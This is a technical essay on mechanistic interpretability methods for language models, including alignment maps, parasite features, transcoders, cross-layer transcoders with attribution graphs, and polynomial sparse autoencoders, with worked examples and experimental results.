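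The activations suggest why the task was hard. At the third layer, the closest pair of activations whose inputs agreed on both comparisons was 0.0003 apart, compared with 0.015 for inputs that disagreed on at least one. The trained network had given nearly identical activations to some inputs that differ only in details it doesn't need, and the map had to separate them again. The "any algorithm" claim holds for unlimited maps, but a map of limited size can fail because of the target, so its score reflects both the target and the map's capacity.

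### Does the map have to generalise?

The most direct reply is that the theorem shows only that φ exists, not that anyone could learn it from a limited number of examples or that it would work on new inputs. Sutter and colleagues make this point themselves and call the construction a form of extreme overfitting. In their experiments, they also failed to find an alignment for one of five separately trained copies of the 410-million-parameter model, even with complex maps, which they put down to poor optimisation.

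Their best evidence for the reply comes from testing on new names. In the main experiments, the training and test sentences were different but could contain the same names. When the test sentences used only new names, the reversible map no longer worked on the random 410-million-parameter model. It still worked perfectly on the trained model, where the linear map also did reasonably well. So the success on the random model depended on familiar names, and a stricter test distinguished it from the trained one.

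Testing an alignment map on new inputs is useful because it can rule out a lookup table, but it can't determine whether the network or the map is doing the calculation. In the equality experiments, the test inputs were freshly sampled lists of numbers, so memorising particular inputs wouldn't have helped much. The maps still scored over 80% on random networks, presumably because they had learned to compare x₁ with x₂ themselves, from activations that preserve most of the input. A map that has learned the algorithm will generalise just as well as a network that has learned it.

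Another option is to look at how complex a map has to be. As the 410-million-parameter model trained, simpler maps gradually became sufficient, and the linear map's accuracy rose roughly in step with the model's own ability. Sutter and colleagues share the intuition that the linear map reflects what the network computes, but say they can't turn it into a formal argument. They add that the linear map's accuracy was sometimes higher than the network's accuracy on the task, so the map may have learned some of the task too. Their non-linear representation dilemma is that strict limits on φ may hide structure the network has, while loose ones let φ supply structure it lacks, and there is no principled way to set the limits.

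### What a computational explanation is for

Philosophers raised this problem in the 1980s and 1990s, when Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that if running a program only means that a system's states map onto the program's states, then almost any physical object runs almost any program. A common response was to require that the map also preserve cause and effect. Theorem 1 shows that this requirement isn't enough in neural networks, because a strange enough map can satisfy it.

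According to Geiger and colleagues, a network implements an algorithm only relative to a chosen class of permitted maps. They illustrate this with another small circuit for the equality task. One component, D₁, checks whether the first pair matches. Another, D₂, calculates the final answer directly from all four inputs. The output copies D₂, and nothing depends on D₁. If we define a new variable that is true when D₁ and D₂ agree, it is true exactly when the second pair matches. Described using D₁ and this new variable, the circuit appears to check each pair and then compare the results, as the obvious step-by-step algorithm does. But to imitate an intervention on "the first pair matches", we have to fix D₁ and also rebuild D₂ so that it works from different inputs. The circuit therefore implements the step-by-step algorithm if we permit maps that require this kind of rebuilding.

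They think the choice should depend on what we want from a computational explanation. They see explanation as a way to answer questions about what would happen if things were different, and to make some prediction and control possible. By that standard, the lookup table in the proof is useless, because to predict the effect of a swap you would need its entry in the table, which already contains the answer.

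This is a good reason to reject the extreme case, but it doesn't settle whether to accept a one-layer reversible map that works on new names, and it doesn't justify allowing only linear maps. Geiger and colleagues wrote in 2025 that nobody had found a causal variable with a non-linear representation in a pretrained large language model. But they also cited small recurrent networks that use a vector's direction to store a symbol's identity and the vector's length to store the symbol's position. This arrangement is not linear, so an auditor who allowed only linear maps would miss it.

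### Parasite features

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that restricting maps to linear ones does not always prevent false explanations, even though a linear map can't hold a lookup table or compare two lists of numbers.

Their example starts with a language model that follows English verb agreement, writing "the key is" but "the keys are". A plainly false explanation is that the model chooses the verb by gender, with "is" after "the man" and "are" after "the woman". Adding one neuron that is −1 for masculine subjects and +1 for feminine ones, with no outgoing connections, does not change the model's behavior on any input. Yet with that neuron added, a linear map can make the false rule pass an interchange test.

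When an experimenter swaps a single coordinate of a linear map, the new activation is

h′ = h_base + [r · (h_source − h_base)] w

The map reads the difference between source and base along a direction r and writes it along a direction w, which can be any two directions with r · w = 1. In a toy example, an activation has two coordinates, one for gender and one for the verb, and the model writes a plural verb whenever the second is positive. "Man" is (−1, −1) and "woman" is (1, −1), since both take singular verbs. Let r = (1, 0) and w = (1, 1). With "man" as the base and "woman" as the source, the map reads a difference of 2 in gender and adds 2 × (1, 1) to the base, which gives (1, 1). The verb coordinate is now positive, so the model writes "are", but only because the map added a connection from gender to the verb that the model did not have.

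A parasite feature is a false link of this kind. It needs a discriminating direction, which separates the inputs by some property, and a steering direction, which changes the output predictably when one moves along it. The map joins the two although they are independent in the network. The paper leaves "independent" partly informal, but suggests two signs of it: the properties are unrelated in the data, or moving along one direction doesn't change the effect of the other.

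The general theorem is that a linear map can make such a link whenever the groups are far enough apart relative to the scatter within them. The map must amplify the difference between groups enough to push every activation across the boundary between outputs, but not so much that small differences within a group also push some across.

Rotations are more constrained because they have to read and write along the same direction and can't amplify. In the toy example, a rotation that mixes gender and verb equally moves "man" to (0, 0), which is on the boundary. But if the gender values were −3 and 3 instead of −1 and 1, the same rotation would move "man" from (−3, −1) to (0, 2), and the verb would become plural. So a rotation can also create a parasite feature if the discriminating direction separates the inputs widely enough.

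### Gendered verbs and carried ones

The experiments used ordinary pretrained models with no added neurons. The maps were only slightly more flexible than rotations. They rotated the whole activation, applied a linear transformation to two of the new coordinates, and swapped one of those two.

For the gender rule, the researchers trained maps on 400 sentence pairs and tested them on 50 new ones, measuring how much a swap raised the odds of the verb form that the false rule predicts. The flexible maps had strong effects across many layers of Pythia-1B, more than rotations did. In Qwen2-1.5B, the best flexible map raised the odds about 17-fold and the best rotation about 8-fold. In GPT-2 Medium, the flexible map raised them roughly 12-fold and the rotation roughly 13-fold. No English speaker or competent language model chooses verbs by gender, so even the rotations' success looks spurious.

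The addition experiment is more worrying than the gender rule, which would fool nobody, because its algorithm is plausible. Llama 3.1 8B adds two-digit numbers with over 99% accuracy, and one hypothesis, from a 2025 benchmark, is that it uses a carry variable, as people do on paper. If the base problem is 27 + 64 = 91, which carries a one, and the source problem is 18 + 11 = 29, which doesn't, then replacing the base's carry with the source's should turn 91 into 81. Rotations had failed to find such a variable, but the slightly more flexible maps succeeded, most clearly at layer 20.

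A researcher might reasonably have announced that Llama's carry variable had finally turned up. The paper gives three reasons for doubt.

First, in the two-dimensional plane that the map had found, problems with and without a carry separated along one diagonal, while moving along the other, perpendicular diagonal changed the model's answer by ten. For comparison, the researchers trained the same kind of map on real subject-verb agreement. Singular and plural subjects already lay in the regions that produced singular and plural verbs, so the direction that separated the subjects could also be the one that changed the verb.

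They also removed the plane from the model's activations. Accuracy on addition fell from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random planes left it at 99.12% on average. This suggests that the model hardly needs the plane to add, but language models can sometimes compensate for a missing part, which weakens this evidence.

The most convincing check was to train maps for rules that can't be right, in which a swapped carry had to change the answer by some amount from one to nine instead of by ten. No sensible method of addition adds 3 to the total because of a carry, yet the maps reached at least 96.6% accuracy for every amount. Their success with ten is therefore almost no evidence that Llama carries the one. Llama may still do so, perhaps in a non-linear form or somewhere else.

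Testing on new inputs doesn't solve this problem. In another experiment, Llama judged the sentiment of sentences such as "The breakfast was impressive and rewarding". The researchers trained a map to make the subject's topic, food or entertainment, control the verdict in place of the adjectives. On test sentences whose nouns and adjectives were all new, swaps made the intended verdict 37 times more likely relative to the other. The map generalised because the model has one direction that distinguishes food from entertainment and another that changes its verdict. Both directions should be credited to the model, and only the connection between them to the map.

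Researchers have already argued about whether such cases are illusions. In 2024, Makelov and colleagues described a similar effect in which the steering direction was dormant during normal operation. Wu and colleagues replied that an intervention isn't necessarily misleading just because it uses directions that later layers ignore. This reply is weaker against parasite features, because their steering directions can be active in normal use and the objection to them is that they make a false algorithm pass as easily as a true one.

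The false addition rules are therefore similar to Hewitt and Liang's random labels. Both measure how well an explainer does when there is nothing to find, and only the margin above that level can be credited to the target. For the carry variable, even a perfect score for the real rule would beat the lowest-scoring of the nine false rules by at most 3.4 percentage points.

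## Transcoders: replacing a layer with a readable imitation

A researcher using an alignment map has to propose an algorithm first, and a flexible enough map can make a false one appear correct. A transcoder is a sparse explainer that learns to imitate one step of the target's computation. The researcher then tries to work out the algorithm from the imitation, without proposing one beforehand.

Each layer of a language model has two parts. Attention moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) then processes each token separately. Both add their outputs to a running total called the residual stream, which the next layer takes as input. The MLP's neurons are hard to interpret directly because most of them respond to many unrelated things.

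Let x be the MLP's input and y its output. An SAE for this layer would compute its code from y and rebuild y from the code. A transcoder computes its code from x instead:

z(x) = S(ReLU(Ex + b))

ŷ = Dz(x) + c

Training minimizes ‖y − ŷ‖², and the other symbols mean the same as in an SAE. An SAE latent only shows that the MLP's output contains some pattern, not what in the input produced it. A transcoder latent is more like a rule, because its row of E is a pattern to look for in x and its column of D is what to add to y when that pattern is present.

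Transcoder latents in different layers connect through a dot product. Suppose latent i writes the vector dᵢ to the residual stream and latent j in a later layer reads along eⱼ. Leaving attention and normalisation aside, latent i adds zᵢ × (eⱼ · dᵢ) to the input of latent j, where zᵢ is the value of latent i. If dᵢ is (2, 0) and eⱼ is (0.5, 1), the dot product is 1, so a value of 3 for latent i adds 3 to the input of latent j. The dot product is the same for every text, and only zᵢ varies. With SAEs, the same connection would run through the MLP's neurons, each of which applies a nonlinearity.

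Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda based their method in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) on this split between fixed and input-dependent terms. They trained transcoders on language models with 120 million, 410 million and 1.4 billion parameters, and found them at least on par with SAEs in sparsity, fidelity and interpretability. So at these sizes, modelling the computation instead of the activation didn't make the latents less readable.

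### What each added part asks of the reader

In a plain transcoder with k active latents, small changes in x can affect ŷ along at most k directions. With 50 active latents and 768-number activations, slight changes to x in at least 718 independent directions have no effect on ŷ. This is a structural weakness because a real MLP responds to changes in many more directions.

The skip transcoder adds a linear path to make up for this:

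ŷ = Dz(x) + Wx + c

The matrix W acts on every input and can replace any roughly linear part of the MLP. For GPT-2 small it would have 768² = 589,824 entries, with no sparsity or labels. Connections between latents are still easy to calculate, but part of the MLP's output now comes through W, which has no latents to inspect. The usual interpretability scores test only the latents, so they don't penalize W. A skip transcoder could therefore fit better at the same legibility score and still leave a person with more to work out.

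The cross-layer transcoder (CLT) deals with repetition. Language models often strengthen the same feature layer after layer. When Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, traced how a model completes "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary per-layer transcoders produced a path of seven latents that all stood for Copenhagen. A CLT latent reads the residual stream at one layer but can write to the MLP output of that layer and of every later one:

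ŷ_ℓ = Σ D_{m→ℓ} z_m, summed over all layers m up to ℓ

Here z_m holds the latents that read at layer m, and D_{m→ℓ} holds what they add to the MLP output at layer ℓ. Latents at the first layer replace the chain of Copenhagen latents, but each latent now has a separate output vector for every layer it writes to. The research model in these experiments has 17 MLPs, so a latent at the first has 17 output vectors. The reader also has to remember that one step in the explanation may represent several steps in the target.

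The largest CLT for this model had 10 million latents, of which 88 were active on an average token, and a normalised reconstruction error of 11.5%. For Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, a CLT with 30 million latents had 235 active and an error of 21.7%. CLTs are more expressive than per-layer transcoders and did better on all the standard measures, including two automated measures of interpretability. On those two, both kinds of transcoder scored well above the models' own neurons, and the CLTs' scores improved with size.

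### A replacement model that cannot be wrong

Replacing every MLP's output with the CLT's, while attention runs as usual, produces a replacement model that can process text by itself. The largest replacement model for the research model had the same most likely next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. These prompts were fairly hard, since they were limited to ones where the original's top prediction was correct but had a probability below 80%. Errors also build up across layers, because each one works from the imperfect output of those before it.

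For a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues remove the mismatch by running the original model, recording the error y − ŷ at every layer and token, and adding these errors back as constants. They also freeze the attention patterns (how much each token draws on each earlier one) and the normalisation factors. This local replacement model gives exactly the same output as the original. But the match is no evidence for the latents, because ŷ + (y − ŷ) equals y whatever ŷ is, even if the latents have random vectors.

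So it matters how much of the model's output comes from the latents and how much from the error terms. An attribution graph shows this for one prompt. Its nodes are the active latents, the prompt's tokens, the error terms and the candidate outputs. An edge's weight is the source's activation times the fixed strength of its connection to the next node. Each latent's incoming edges add up to its value before the activation threshold. Error terms have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so tracing back from the output stops whenever it reaches one.

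The replacement score is the share of the influence on the output that traces back to the prompt. If an output gets 80% of its input from one latent and 20% from an error term, and that latent gets half its input from the prompt and half from another error term, the score is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. On one example prompt, a CLT scored 0.61 and per-layer transcoders with the same total number of latents scored 0.37. On another prompt, the average path from prompt to output was 2.3 steps with the CLT and 3.7 without it. Shorter paths are easier to read, but they are more faithful only if the target also uses the shorter path.

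Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. Automatic pruning removes about nine-tenths of the nodes, and researchers then group by hand the latents that have similar roles. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) estimates that the graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts tried, and the published cases come from these successes.

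Some failures follow directly from the method. Haiku answers correctly when asked which year World War II ended, with 1945 as option B. The graph attributes the answer to a latent for tokens that follow "(b)", but it doesn't show how the model identified B as the right option, because that happened in the frozen attention patterns. When a request for malware was written in scrambled letters, almost every node on the scrambled words was an error term, so nobody could trace where Haiku's refusal came from.

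### Dallas, Texas, Austin

The Dallas experiment began with an attribution graph for the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completes with "Austin". The model could have memorised the link between Dallas and Austin, or it could first work out the state and then recall its capital. In the graph, latents for Dallas activate latents for Texas, which promote "Austin". Latents for the word "capital" activate a group that promotes the names of capitals in general. The graph also contains a more direct path from Dallas to Austin, and Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the two routes coexist.

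They then intervened on Haiku itself. When they suppressed the Dallas latents, the Texas latents weakened but those for naming a capital hardly changed, and Haiku answered with other state capitals. When they suppressed the latents for naming a capital, it answered with words that weren't capitals. They made Haiku answer "Sacramento" by suppressing the Texas latents and activating the California latents, which they took from the graph of a similar prompt about Oakland.

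Matching outputs could not have established this. Suppose Haiku had only memorised that Dallas goes with Austin, while the CLT reached the same outputs in two steps. The graph would still contain Texas, and the local replacement model would still output "Austin". But replacing Texas with California should have had no such effect on Haiku, because nothing in its own computation of the answer would depend on the state. In the experiment, Haiku's own later layers produced "Sacramento" from the vectors the CLT supplied for the swap.

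This is also stronger evidence than a successful swap with an alignment map. Gradient descent trains those maps to make swaps succeed, whereas the CLT was trained only to reproduce MLP outputs on general text. Lindsey and colleagues also labelled and grouped the latents before measuring any effects. They did have some freedom in how they intervened, and to change an output they often had to push latents to negative multiples of their original values instead of zero. Ameisen and colleagues typically tried several layers for an intervention and used the one with the largest effect.

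Effects on other latents are weaker evidence than effects on the output. With attention frozen, suppressing one latent almost automatically weakens the latents directly connected to it, because the experiment uses the same fixed weights as the graph. This partly explains why suppressing Dallas weakens Texas. A better test is whether the predicted effects continue further along the path, and Lindsey and colleagues treat changes in the model's output as the most important check. Even then, as Šekrst and Geld point out, the latents the researchers manipulate belong to the transcoder. The swap is good evidence that something in Haiku plays the role of "Texas", but not that Haiku divides up its computation as the CLT does.

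Ameisen and colleagues also tested the method more systematically, on 20 prompts. They suppressed each latent in turn and compared the effects on later latents with the influence that the graphs predicted. The rank correlation was 0.72 (1 would be perfect agreement). In a stricter test, they applied the same disturbances to the original model and the local replacement model, then compared how their activations changed. One layer later, the changes pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8), but after several layers they agreed much less. The larger CLTs fitted best and had the most readable latents, but they matched the original model's response to these disturbances slightly less well in direction and much less well in size.

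Other groups can now repeat such experiments, since Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen describe tools that build attribution graphs for open models such as Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B.

### The right output by the wrong mechanism

Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, describes a small case in which a transcoder matches its target by different means. Here is a simplified version. The target has three neurons and computes y = (ReLU(x₁), ReLU(x₂), ReLU(x₃)). Most training inputs have one number between 0 and 1 and zeros elsewhere, but the input (1, 1, 1) also comes up often. A transcoder could use these four latents:

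- ReLU(x₁ − x₂ − x₃), which it adds to y₁
- ReLU(x₂ − x₁ − x₃), which it adds to y₂
- ReLU(x₃ − x₁ − x₂), which it adds to y₃
- ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2), which it adds to all three outputs

On (0.7, 0, 0), only the first latent is active, and the output is (0.7, 0, 0). On (1, 1, 1), the first three latents are zero and the fourth is 1, so the output is (1, 1, 1). The transcoder reproduces the target's output exactly on every training input with at most one active latent. A faithful copy of the target would require three active latents on (1, 1, 1), so the sparsity penalty favours the unfaithful version.

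If the last input drops from 1 to 0.5, the target outputs (1, 1, 0.5), but the transcoder outputs (0.5, 0.5, 0.5). If it drops to 0, the target outputs (1, 1, 0) and the transcoder outputs (0, 0, 0). Each of the target's outputs depends only on its own input, while the transcoder has memorised the whole pattern and raises or lowers all three outputs together.

In Olah's experiment, the target computed absolute values. The transcoder found the right solution on ordinary data, but when a single input made up 5% of the data, it learned a latent for that input. Memorisation grew with the product of the input's frequency and the strength of the sparsity penalty. A transcoder for a language model might similarly learn a latent for a licence notice that appears thousands of times in a text collection. That latent would be easy to label, and the label would correctly describe when it is active, but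 the target might have no mechanism specific to the notice.

An SAE avoids this particular error because it doesn't model how the target computes anything. A method that decomposes the target's own weights also avoids it, because it doesn't learn a separate mechanism. Olah calls his results preliminary and thinks the danger is limited for per-layer transcoders, which have to match the target again after every layer. Similarly, two sorting programs forced to have the same memory contents after every step would probably have to be the same program.

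A CLT loosens this constraint because its latents can skip layers. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) uses a toy model with known true-or-false logic to show that CLTs can rewrite a deep circuit as a sum of shallow ones. To see why a CLT might learn to do this, imagine a target whose first layer computes "A and B" and whose second layer combines the result with C. A faithful transcoder needs two active latents when all three are true. A CLT can instead have one first-layer latent for "A and B and C" that writes the right values to both layers' outputs, and another for "A and B but not C". One active latent is then always enough, so the code is sparser and the outputs still match, but the explanation no longer includes the intermediate step.

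Ameisen and colleagues had already noticed something similar with the Copenhagen prompt. In their per-layer graph, latents for Copenhagen and Denmark strengthened each other over several layers, but the CLT graph didn't show this. A CLT is more likely to omit an intermediate step than to add a false one, which makes the Texas step more credible. The direct path from Dallas to Austin is less certain, because it could be a shortcut in Haiku or a longer path whose intermediate steps the CLT has omitted.

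### Matching the response as well as the output

Training the transcoder to respond to small changes as the target does can discourage the wrong mechanism. The Jacobian of a layer is a table of how much each output changes per small change in each input. At (1, 1, 1), or just below it, the target's Jacobian in the example has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, while the transcoder's has ones everywhere. Olah added a penalty for the difference between the two tables, which removed the memorised latent but left some of the others slightly distorted. Latents that have large weights but are barely active can also make the penalty less effective, because they change the Jacobian with little loss of sparsity. Olah doubts that a perfect match is desirable in a real model, because superposition probably adds small entries to the Jacobian that don't correspond to any mechanism worth modelling.

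Another approach is to change the explainer's parts. Lindsey, Chen and colleagues argue in *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms* that transcoders "shatter" a computation into tiny pieces. In their example, the attribution graph for Haiku adding 36 and 59 has separate paths for the last digit and for the rough size of the sum. The last-digit path uses latents that work like entries in a lookup table, such as one for a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9.

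Ameisen and colleagues explain why a single latent can't stand for "the sum is 5". Before the threshold, a latent's value is one quantity that depends on the first number plus another that depends on the second. Its values for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 therefore have the same total as its values for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4. If the latent is active on both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, it must also be active on 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, neither of which equals 5. Haiku's neurons have the same limitation, so its computation may really include a lookup step. But other research suggests that language models arrange numbers geometrically, so that simple transformations can do arithmetic. Lindsey, Chen and colleagues think the lookup table is accurate in a sense but misses that structure.

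Their alternative replaces each latent's fixed output vector with a matrix:

ŷ = Σ φ(eₜ · x − bₜ) UₜVₜx, summed over the transforms t

The function φ determines whether transform t is active and how strongly, and UₜVₜ is a matrix that acts on the whole input. With equal numbers of parameters and active units, these mixtures had much lower error than transcoders on the middle layer of Haiku. Even the smallest mixture beat transcoders that used 1,024 times as much compute. On the smaller research model, the mixtures' Jacobians were also much closer to the target's, while the transcoders' Jacobians moved further away as the transcoders grew.

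The better Jacobian is a reason to credit some of the gain to structure in the target, because it tests how outputs change with the input as well as the outputs themselves. But the comparison at equal sparsity favors the mixtures, because an active latent has one input direction and one output direction, while an active transform in these experiments has between 32 and 512 of each. People can describe when a transform is active about as easily as they can for a latent (one transform was active on Spanish text, for instance), but what the transform then does is harder to describe. In one graph, a "France" latent activated a "Paris" latent through a "France" transform, which adds little to what we already know from the latents.

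In *Towards Interpretability Without Sacrifice* (2025), Oldfield and colleagues independently developed a closely related method, the Mixture of Decoders. Its matrices share parameters, which lets each have full rank. It outperformed both plain and skip transcoders on the trade-off between sparsity and accuracy, and was competitive on interpretability measures.

### A language model with known parts

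Nobody knows the true decomposition in the experiments on ordinary language models. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a five-layer language model with 256-dimensional activations on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. Its MLPs are sparse by design. Each has 8,192 neurons but keeps only the eight most active for each token, so its output is exactly a sum of eight known vectors, each multiplied by its neuron's activation.

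The neurons are also readable. On an automated labelling test like the one in *SAEBench*, they scored 0.866, compared with 0.605 for an ordinary model that predicts text equally well and 0.5 for guessing. One neuron activates on the moral at the end of a story, and another on loud noises.

Korznikov and colleagues trained an SAE and a transcoder on the middle layer. Both tried to reproduce the MLP's output, the SAE from that output and the transcoder from the MLP's input. Both had 8,192 latents with eight active, so they had the right size and sparsity. Besides reconstruction error, the researchers measured how well each method recovered the true vectors. For each neuron's output vector, they found the most similar decoder vector by cosine similarity, then averaged these values over all neurons. They repeated the comparison with other sparsity limits and with two other designs. BatchTopK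 sets the limit across a whole batch of tokens instead of each one, and Matryoshka trains nested dictionaries, so that the smaller ones also have to reconstruct well. The results are averages over three runs:

| Sparsity method | Transcoder error | SAE error | Transcoder similarity | SAE similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, 8 active | 0.0094 | 0.0358 | 0.709 | 0.464 |
| TopK, 4 active | 0.0237 | 0.0681 | 0.661 | 0.378 |
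| TopK, 16 active | 0.0068 | 0.0247 | 0.720 | 0.469 |
| BatchTopK, 8 active | 0.0099 | 0.0451 | 0.701 | 0.411 |
| Matryoshka, 8 active | 0.0361 | 0.0528 | 0.559 | 0.365 |

The transcoder beat the SAE in every configuration, which is surprising at first because the SAE receives the vector it has to reproduce. But the SAE only has to find a dictionary that rebuilds the outputs well, and with 8,192 vectors in 256 dimensions there may be many besides the true one. The transcoder also has to find patterns in the input that activate the right latents, which rules out many of the wrong dictionaries. The SAE's encoder may also be part of the problem, since a single matrix and a threshold may not be enough to tell from the output which eight neurons were active.

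The absolute numbers are less encouraging than the ranking. By a rough calculation, 8,192 random directions in 256 dimensions would score about 0.24 for similarity, so the SAE's 0.464 is not far above chance. Even the transcoder, with the correct number of latents, the correct sparsity and a reconstruction error below 1%, scored only 0.709, which means a typical vector was about 45 degrees from the true one.

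An obvious objection is that the transcoder has almost the same form as the MLP it imitates. Korznikov and colleagues reply that it also did better with the wrong sparsity limit and with the other two designs, where the forms differ. This only partly answers the objection, because every version still multiplies the input by a matrix, keeps a few large values and adds up their vectors, just as the target does. An ordinary MLP has many more neurons active at once, and nobody knows whether a sparse set of true parts underlies them. The experiment shows that when such parts exist, learning the computation identifies them better than learning the output, but it can't show that they exist in GPT-2 or Claude.

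In the same paper, Korznikov and colleagues trained an ordinary dense MLP with 1,024 neurons to imitate the sparse one. Each dense neuron mixed about 150 of the sparse neurons, much as the superposition hypothesis would predict. A harder test would be to train a transcoder on this dense copy. If it could recover the original 8,192 vectors, that would be much better evidence that the method works on ordinary models.

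On an ordinary image model, transcoders have only a small lead over SAEs. *DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) compared the two on FLUX.1 schnell, a text-to-image model, at three depths in both its text and image pathways. With identical architectures, the transcoders matched or modestly beat the SAEs in all six comparisons. The large gap on the Sparse Transformer may therefore be due largely to how well that model suits a transcoder.

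The main advantage of transcoders in FLUX was the attribution graph. The model tends to paint a stop sign red even when the prompt asks for a white one. Mazur and colleagues suppressed its "red" latent and three others, chosen either from the graph or by how often they were active together with "red". The second method would also work with an SAE. Over eight prompts with similar colour problems, suppressing the latents chosen from the graph produced the requested colour in 82.1% of images, compared with 76.7% for the second method, a difference that was not statistically significant. But it destroyed the object less often, in 13.8% of images compared with 21.7%.

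## Interaction terms: polynomial decoders and bilinear autoencoders

In SAEs and transcoders, each active latent adds to the output exactly what it would add alone. Koromilas and colleagues object that language doesn't work by addition. "Starbucks", the coffee company, means more than "star" plus "coffee". An SAE can give Starbucks its own latent, but then the explanation no longer shows the parts. If it uses the latents for "star" and "coffee" instead, the sum is the same as for a text that just mentions both.

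Two recent designs let an explainer multiply as well as add. PolySAE multiplies latents by each other in the decoder, while bilinear autoencoders multiply the activation's entries by each other. In related work, Claflin's *Feature Integration Spaces* proposes that networks use two complementary spaces, one to encode which features are present and the other to encode how they combine.

### A decoder that multiplies latents

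PolySAE keeps the ordinary SAE encoder, so each latent still has one direction in activation space that it looks for. The decoder first compresses the code z into a shorter vector q = Uᵀz, and the reconstruction is

x̂ = c + C₁q + λ₂C₂(p ∗ p) + λ₃C₃(p ∗ p ∗ p)

For GPT-2 small, z has 16,384 entries, q has 768, and p is the first 64 entries of q. The sign ∗ means entry-by-entry multiplication, so p ∗ p contains the squares of those 64 entries and p ∗ p ∗ p contains their cubes. The matrices C₁, C₂ and C₃ turn q, the squares and the cubes into vectors of 768 numbers. Training fits these matrices, U, and the weights λ₂ and λ₃. If both weights are zero, the decoder reduces to an ordinary SAE decoder with D = C₁Uᵀ.

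The interactions come from the squaring and cubing, because each entry of p is a weighted sum of latents. Suppose one entry gives "star" a weight of 0.5 and "coffee" a weight of 0.4, and the two latents have the values 2 and 3. The entry is then 1 + 1.2 = 2.2, and its square is 1 + 1.44 + 2.4 = 4.84. The 2.4 is the interaction, since it disappears if either latent is zero. The 1 and the 1.44 come from each latent multiplied by itself, so even a latent that is active alone no longer contributes in proportion to its value. In general, the squares make latents i and j jointly add

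2λ₂zᵢzⱼ Σ uᵢᵣuⱼᵣcᵣ, summed over r from 1 to 64

where uᵢᵣ is the weight of latent i in entry r of p, and cᵣ is column r of C₂.

A separate 768-number vector for every pair of latents would take about 100 billion parameters. Because all pairs share the same 64 columns, PolySAE has only about 3% more parameters than the ordinary SAE. Training keeps the columns of U orthonormal (of length 1 and at right angles to each other) so that the shared sums don't duplicate one another.

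### Better probes at about the same error

Koromilas and colleagues compared PolySAEs with ordinary SAEs on GPT-2 small, Pythia-410M, Pythia-1.4B and Gemma-2-2B, using TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka versions of each. They don't claim that PolySAEs reconstruct better. PolySAE's squared error was slightly higher in seven of the twelve comparisons, slightly lower in three and equal in two. The proportion of loss recovered after splicing differed by at most 0.003.

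This is a little surprising, because PolySAE's decoder can do everything an ordinary one can, so we might expect the error to fall if activations contained large products of the kind it models. Adding interaction capacity by raising the number of shared columns above 64 on GPT-2 didn't reduce the error either.

PolySAE's gain was in probing, which was tested on six tasks that included recognising a text's language, a news story's topic and a product review's sentiment. For each task, the researchers chose the single latent whose average value differed most between the classes and trained a classifier on that latent alone. They scored the classifier by F1, which combines the share of its positive answers that are right with the share of true cases it finds. PolySAE's F1 was about 8 points higher on average, with gains from 0.7 points (Gemma with TopK) to 12.3.

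The classifier in this test sees only the latents, so the interaction terms can contribute to the gap only by changing what the encoder learns. Koromilas and colleagues suggest that the terms absorb variation due to context, which leaves each latent more focused on one concept. The results with five latents instead of one fit this explanation. Ordinary SAEs catch up somewhat, so they had some of the same information spread over more latents. The average gap over the twelve comparisons shrinks from 8.3 points to 5.5. On GPT-2 with TopK it shrinks from 10.8 to 2.4, and on Gemma with TopK the ordinary SAE moves 7 points ahead.

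PolySAE also constrains its projection to be orthonormal. On GPT-2, this constraint alone added 2.9 points, but every version in that comparison had interaction terms. The comparison lacks a version that keeps the orthonormal projection but holds λ₂ and λ₃ at zero throughout training. If that version matched PolySAE's 77.9, the improvement would be due to how the projection affects training.

Probing scores are also weak evidence that a dictionary has found the right parts. Korznikov and colleagues found that SAEs with random or nearly random parts scored 0.69 on sparse probing, compared with 0.72 for fully trained ones. PolySAE's gain is bigger than that difference, but it can't show that the parts are right when the score barely separates learned dictionaries from random ones. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) reports the effects of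 removing single latents in four pairs of models and SAEs. Where the removal had any effect, predictions from a probe had the right sign in only 17–35% of cases, which is worse than guessing, while predictions from gradients had the right sign in 91–97%.

Koromilas and colleagues also report that the Wasserstein distance between the two classes' latent values was 2 to 10 times larger in PolySAE. But this distance grows with the scale of the latents. Doubling every latent in an ordinary SAE and halving its decoder vectors would double the distance without changing the reconstructions.

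### What the interaction weights show

For more direct evidence about the interactions, Koromilas and colleagues examined pairs of the 10,000 most active latents in a million web texts. Across these pairs, the strength of the learned interaction had a correlation of 0.06 with the number of tokens on which both latents were active. In an ordinary SAE, the covariance between two latents' values had a correlation of 0.82 with the equivalent count. Koromilas and colleagues conclude that the interactions reflect composition and not just frequency.

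The comparison is uneven because a covariance is computed from the latents' values on the same texts, so it is naturally larger for pairs that are often active together. The interaction strength is computed from the weights, and random weights would also give a correlation near zero with the counts. The 0.06 therefore shows that the decoder hasn't simply copied the co-occurrence statistics, but we would also see it if most of the interactions were noise. Some noise is likely because the weights that determine one pair's interaction also affect thousands of other pairs, so two latents can end up with a strong interaction even if they were never active together in training.

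Many of the examples are easy to understand. A latent for the ending "-ers" interacts with one for administration on "administrators", and one for genetics interacts with one for "mod" on "genetically-modified". To estimate how common such cases are, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini rate how well sentences with both latents active matched the combined concept. Of 70,000 pairs with a noticeable interaction, 8,550 (12%) scored above 0.9. But a sentence that activates both the genetics and "mod" latents will often be about genetic modification, whatever the decoder does with them. The scores would be more informative if compared with those for pairs with almost no interaction.

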